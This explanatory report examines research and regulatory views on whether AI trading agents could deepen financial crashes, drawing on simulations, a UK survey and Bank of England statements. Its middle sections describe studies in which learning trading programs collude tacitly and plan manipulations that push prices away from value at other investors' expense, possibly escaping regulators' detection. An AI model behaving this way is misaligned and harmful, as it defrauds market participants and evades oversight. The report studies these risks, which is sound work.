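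These figures compare a market with agents to a market without them, not to one with robo-advisers. Robo-advisers with the same rules would have sold in 2020 too. If the earlier ratio of 1.47 to 1.90 applied here, which is uncertain, robo-advisers would have deepened the crash by roughly 450 to 580 basis points, and only the remaining 270 to 410 would be due to how the agents trade. Actual 2020 prices also reflect sales by funds that used volatility targets at the time.

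### How far the assumptions decide the result

The simulated agents follow hand-written rules rather than using language models, though Kohli based their settings partly on measurements of real models. A conventional program that checked risk every day and sold at once would therefore have produced the same losses, and a language model that reviewed portfolios once a month might have produced smaller ones. The ratio of 1.47 to 1.90 measures the effect of making automated selling faster and less staggered, not the effect of replacing a written rule with a learned system that acts at the same speed.

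Real agents could behave better or worse than the simulated ones. A language model might advise a client to wait because shares had become cheap, or it might react to the same alarming headlines as every other model and sell before any risk limit required it. A firm could also let a fixed risk rule override its language model, which would make Kohli's simulation more realistic.

The size of the falls depends on how strongly trades move prices. Extreme selling was 0.93% when Kohli halved this effect and 3.09% when Kohli increased it by half. The simulation has no investors who look for bargains or trade ahead of the agents. In some runs, Kohli assumed that other traders would pull back as markets became volatile, as many did in the Flash Crash. Under the strongest version of this assumption, the agents' selling grew without limit in one market out of three, but every market stayed stable when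 all the safeguards were in place.

The safeguards cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% in each of the other checks. Those checks did not include the comparison with robo-advisers, so the evidence that selling rules need to be staggered is stronger than the evidence for the exact ratio between the two kinds of adviser.

### Collusion without an agreement

Kohli's agents could not learn, so they could not cause harm that nobody had written into a program. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied trading programs that do learn. Each program had private information about an asset's value and used reinforcement learning to maximize its profit, trying different actions and gradually repeating those that earned the most. The programs came to earn more than competition would have allowed, without any agreement, communication or intent to cooperate.

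Traders can earn more by cooperating. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. If both buy 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each gains $1,600. If both buy 300, the price rises to $106 and each gains $1,800. But if one buys 400 while the other buys 300, the first gains $2,000 and the second $1,500. Without some way of discouraging this, both would end up buying 400.

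Trading programs can learn to discourage aggressive trading by watching the price. If the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, each program trades aggressively for a while, and everyone earns less. A program that trades aggressively for extra profit often enough learns that an extra $200 today costs it more than $200 later. It can learn this without being told that the other traders are retaliating, or even that there are other traders.

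A shared flaw in learning can have the same result. Aggressive trades sometimes lose money by bad luck, and a program may then abandon them without learning that they are usually profitable. If all the programs do this, they all trade cautiously and make higher profits. Regulators worry about correlated mistakes of this kind, but this one benefits the programs' owners.

Other investors bear the cost. In the example, the price stops at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value of $112, so anyone who sells receives less. This is a steady loss rather than a crash. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a lot of practice against the same opponents, which a real market may not offer because its participants change.

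### Planning ahead to create a crash

A later study links learning more directly to crashes. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gave learning traders the ability to plan, that is, to estimate how a trade now would change their opportunities later. The simulated market also has feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and traders who would normally correct wrong prices but have limited funds.

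In this market, a few well-informed traders can profit by pushing the price away from what the asset is worth. If an asset is worth $100, they might sell together until the price reaches $95. Feedback investors see the fall and sell too, which takes the price to $85. The informed traders then buy the asset back for much less than they sold it for, and the investors who sold near the bottom lose money. The same scheme works in reverse with a price bubble.

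The scheme is hard to carry out for two reasons. Once the price has reached $85, each informed trader wants to buy before the others, which would end the scheme early. If one of them holds back at the start and the price barely falls, the others can do little to punish it. Dou found that the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by basing their trades on price movements. When there were many feedback investors, the programs settled on strategies that created such price swings and made the market much more fragile.

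A planning program could exploit Kohli's agents, because their risk rules make them sell after prices fall. Neither study put the two kinds of trader in the same market. If both became common, a planning program could learn to start selling that the fixed rules would continue, and a crash might begin without any outside shock.

### Whether learned manipulation is an accident

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), an article from Dou and Goldstein's business school, describes the AI traders as coordinating "to manipulate" feedback investors. Manipulation that people intend is not an accident, but the resulting loss would be one if a firm told its program only to make money and did not foresee the scheme. It would stop being an accident once the firm noticed what its program was doing and let it continue.

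The replacement test is hard to apply here. A hand-written program that placed the same orders would do the same damage, but a market manipulator would have had to write the scheme into it. An ordinary hand-written program would not invent the scheme. Learning therefore allows a well-meaning firm to cause by accident a kind of loss that previously required bad intentions.

This challenges the view that AI adds little to severity more strongly than Kohli's results do, because the harm comes from learning itself rather than from speed. It is still only a possibility, since the programs learned in a small artificial market, and real exchanges and regulators monitor trading for signs of manipulation. They might, however, find a learned scheme harder to recognise than one a person planned, or harder to punish if the law required proof of intent.

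### Why AI could make a crisis faster

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in a 2025 paper that AI will probably make financial crises faster and more severe. Their argument covers banks and other institutions as well as traders. Kohli summarises it as resting on shared data, speed and strategic complementarities, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more others take it.

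Selling in a panic is one such situation. Imagine that a fund loses $2 million if it sells now. If it waits, it loses nothing as long as the other funds wait too, but $10 million if they sell. Selling is better whenever the fund thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the others will sell:

chance that others sell × $10 million > $2 million

Human managers would reach different estimates at different times, and some would spend the afternoon making calls before deciding. AI systems with the same data might all estimate the chance at 21% within a second of each other. They would then all sell, each for a sensible reason, even if no fund had been in trouble that morning.

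A faster crisis also leaves less time for a rescue. Central banks often stop a panic by lending to institutions that are short of cash, but officials may need hours or days to decide on a loan. If withdrawals that once took three days take an hour, the money may be gone before the officials meet. A circuit breaker can pause share trading, but not every deposit, loan or private contract can be paused in the same way.

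Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could also steady the system, depending on how severe the shock is and what objectives people give the AI. In the example, if every system put the chance of others selling at 19%, all of them would wait and no panic would begin. Fast, similar decisions would then prevent small crises but make it more likely that a large shock would push all the systems over the threshold together.

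Their conclusion holds only if AI systems are allowed to move large sums, draw on much the same information, and act faster than the authorities can respond. Conventional programs can meet all three conditions, and the portfolio insurance programs of 1987 largely did. AI would also be able to predict what competitors are about to do, which a fixed formula can't. How much this matters depends on how many decisions firms hand over to AI.

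### What financial firms let AI do

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86% of firms had adopted AI but that its use to trade autonomously remained limited, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

Firms use agents mostly to advise people. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. On a separate question about autonomy, 46% reported having agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% agents with broad autonomy.

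Fewer than one in ten surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices, so the survey's percentages are approximate.

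Investment funds can still use learned systems when agents are restricted. For years they have used narrower models to forecast prices or decide when to place an order, and a bad forecast can still lose a lot of money.

The survey also partly supports the concern about poor understanding. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing arrangements that firms reported, so a mistake by one of them could affect many firms at once, including firms that never let an agent place a trade.

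### What the Bank of England expects

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no risk to the financial system as a whole from the current use of AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk, along with closer links between important parts of the system such as trading in UK government bonds. He also said the Bank should keep asking whether it had missed something.

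By November 2026 Hall was warning more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulations of learning traders make collusion more plausible, and the Flash Crash showed how quickly buyers can disappear even without AI. Hall's two assessments are compatible, because the earlier one was mainly about how firms were using AI at the time and the later one about what agents might do.

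The Bank's official view in April 2026, set out in Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, was that firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. Business Quarter reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. The committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

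Recent market stress has been attributed to causes other than AI traders. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, says hedge funds reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. It mentions no disruption caused by AI traders. It mentions swings in investors' hopes for AI companies, but a fall in those companies' share prices is not an accident caused by AI software. The evidence that trading agents would deepen a crash comes from simulations, and Kohli notes that large-scale data on trading by agents like the simulated ones do not yet exist.

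### A comparison using real language models

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a more direct comparison. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models will manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The project was still under way as of June 2026, and the researchers plan to observe how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to restrictions over time.

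A poster for the BIS project, also titled *Project Logos*, lists further aims, including finding out what makes the managers act alike, whether they amplify losses under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. In her April letter, Breeden mentioned that researchers could explore whether the goals firms give their agents should take account of the public interest, so that an agent would weigh market stability against its owner's profit. Such a goal has no real equivalent in a simple hand-written rule.

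The comparison will be most informative if both kinds of manager can trade equally often, hold equally large accounts and face the same risk limits. If the language models could trade every minute and the rule-based managers only once a month, a deeper crash might again reflect speed rather than learning. Whether the language models look dangerous or cautious could also depend on which rules they are compared with. A fund that always keeps 60% of its money in shares has to buy after prices fall, which softens a crash, while one that follows portfolio insurance has to sell.
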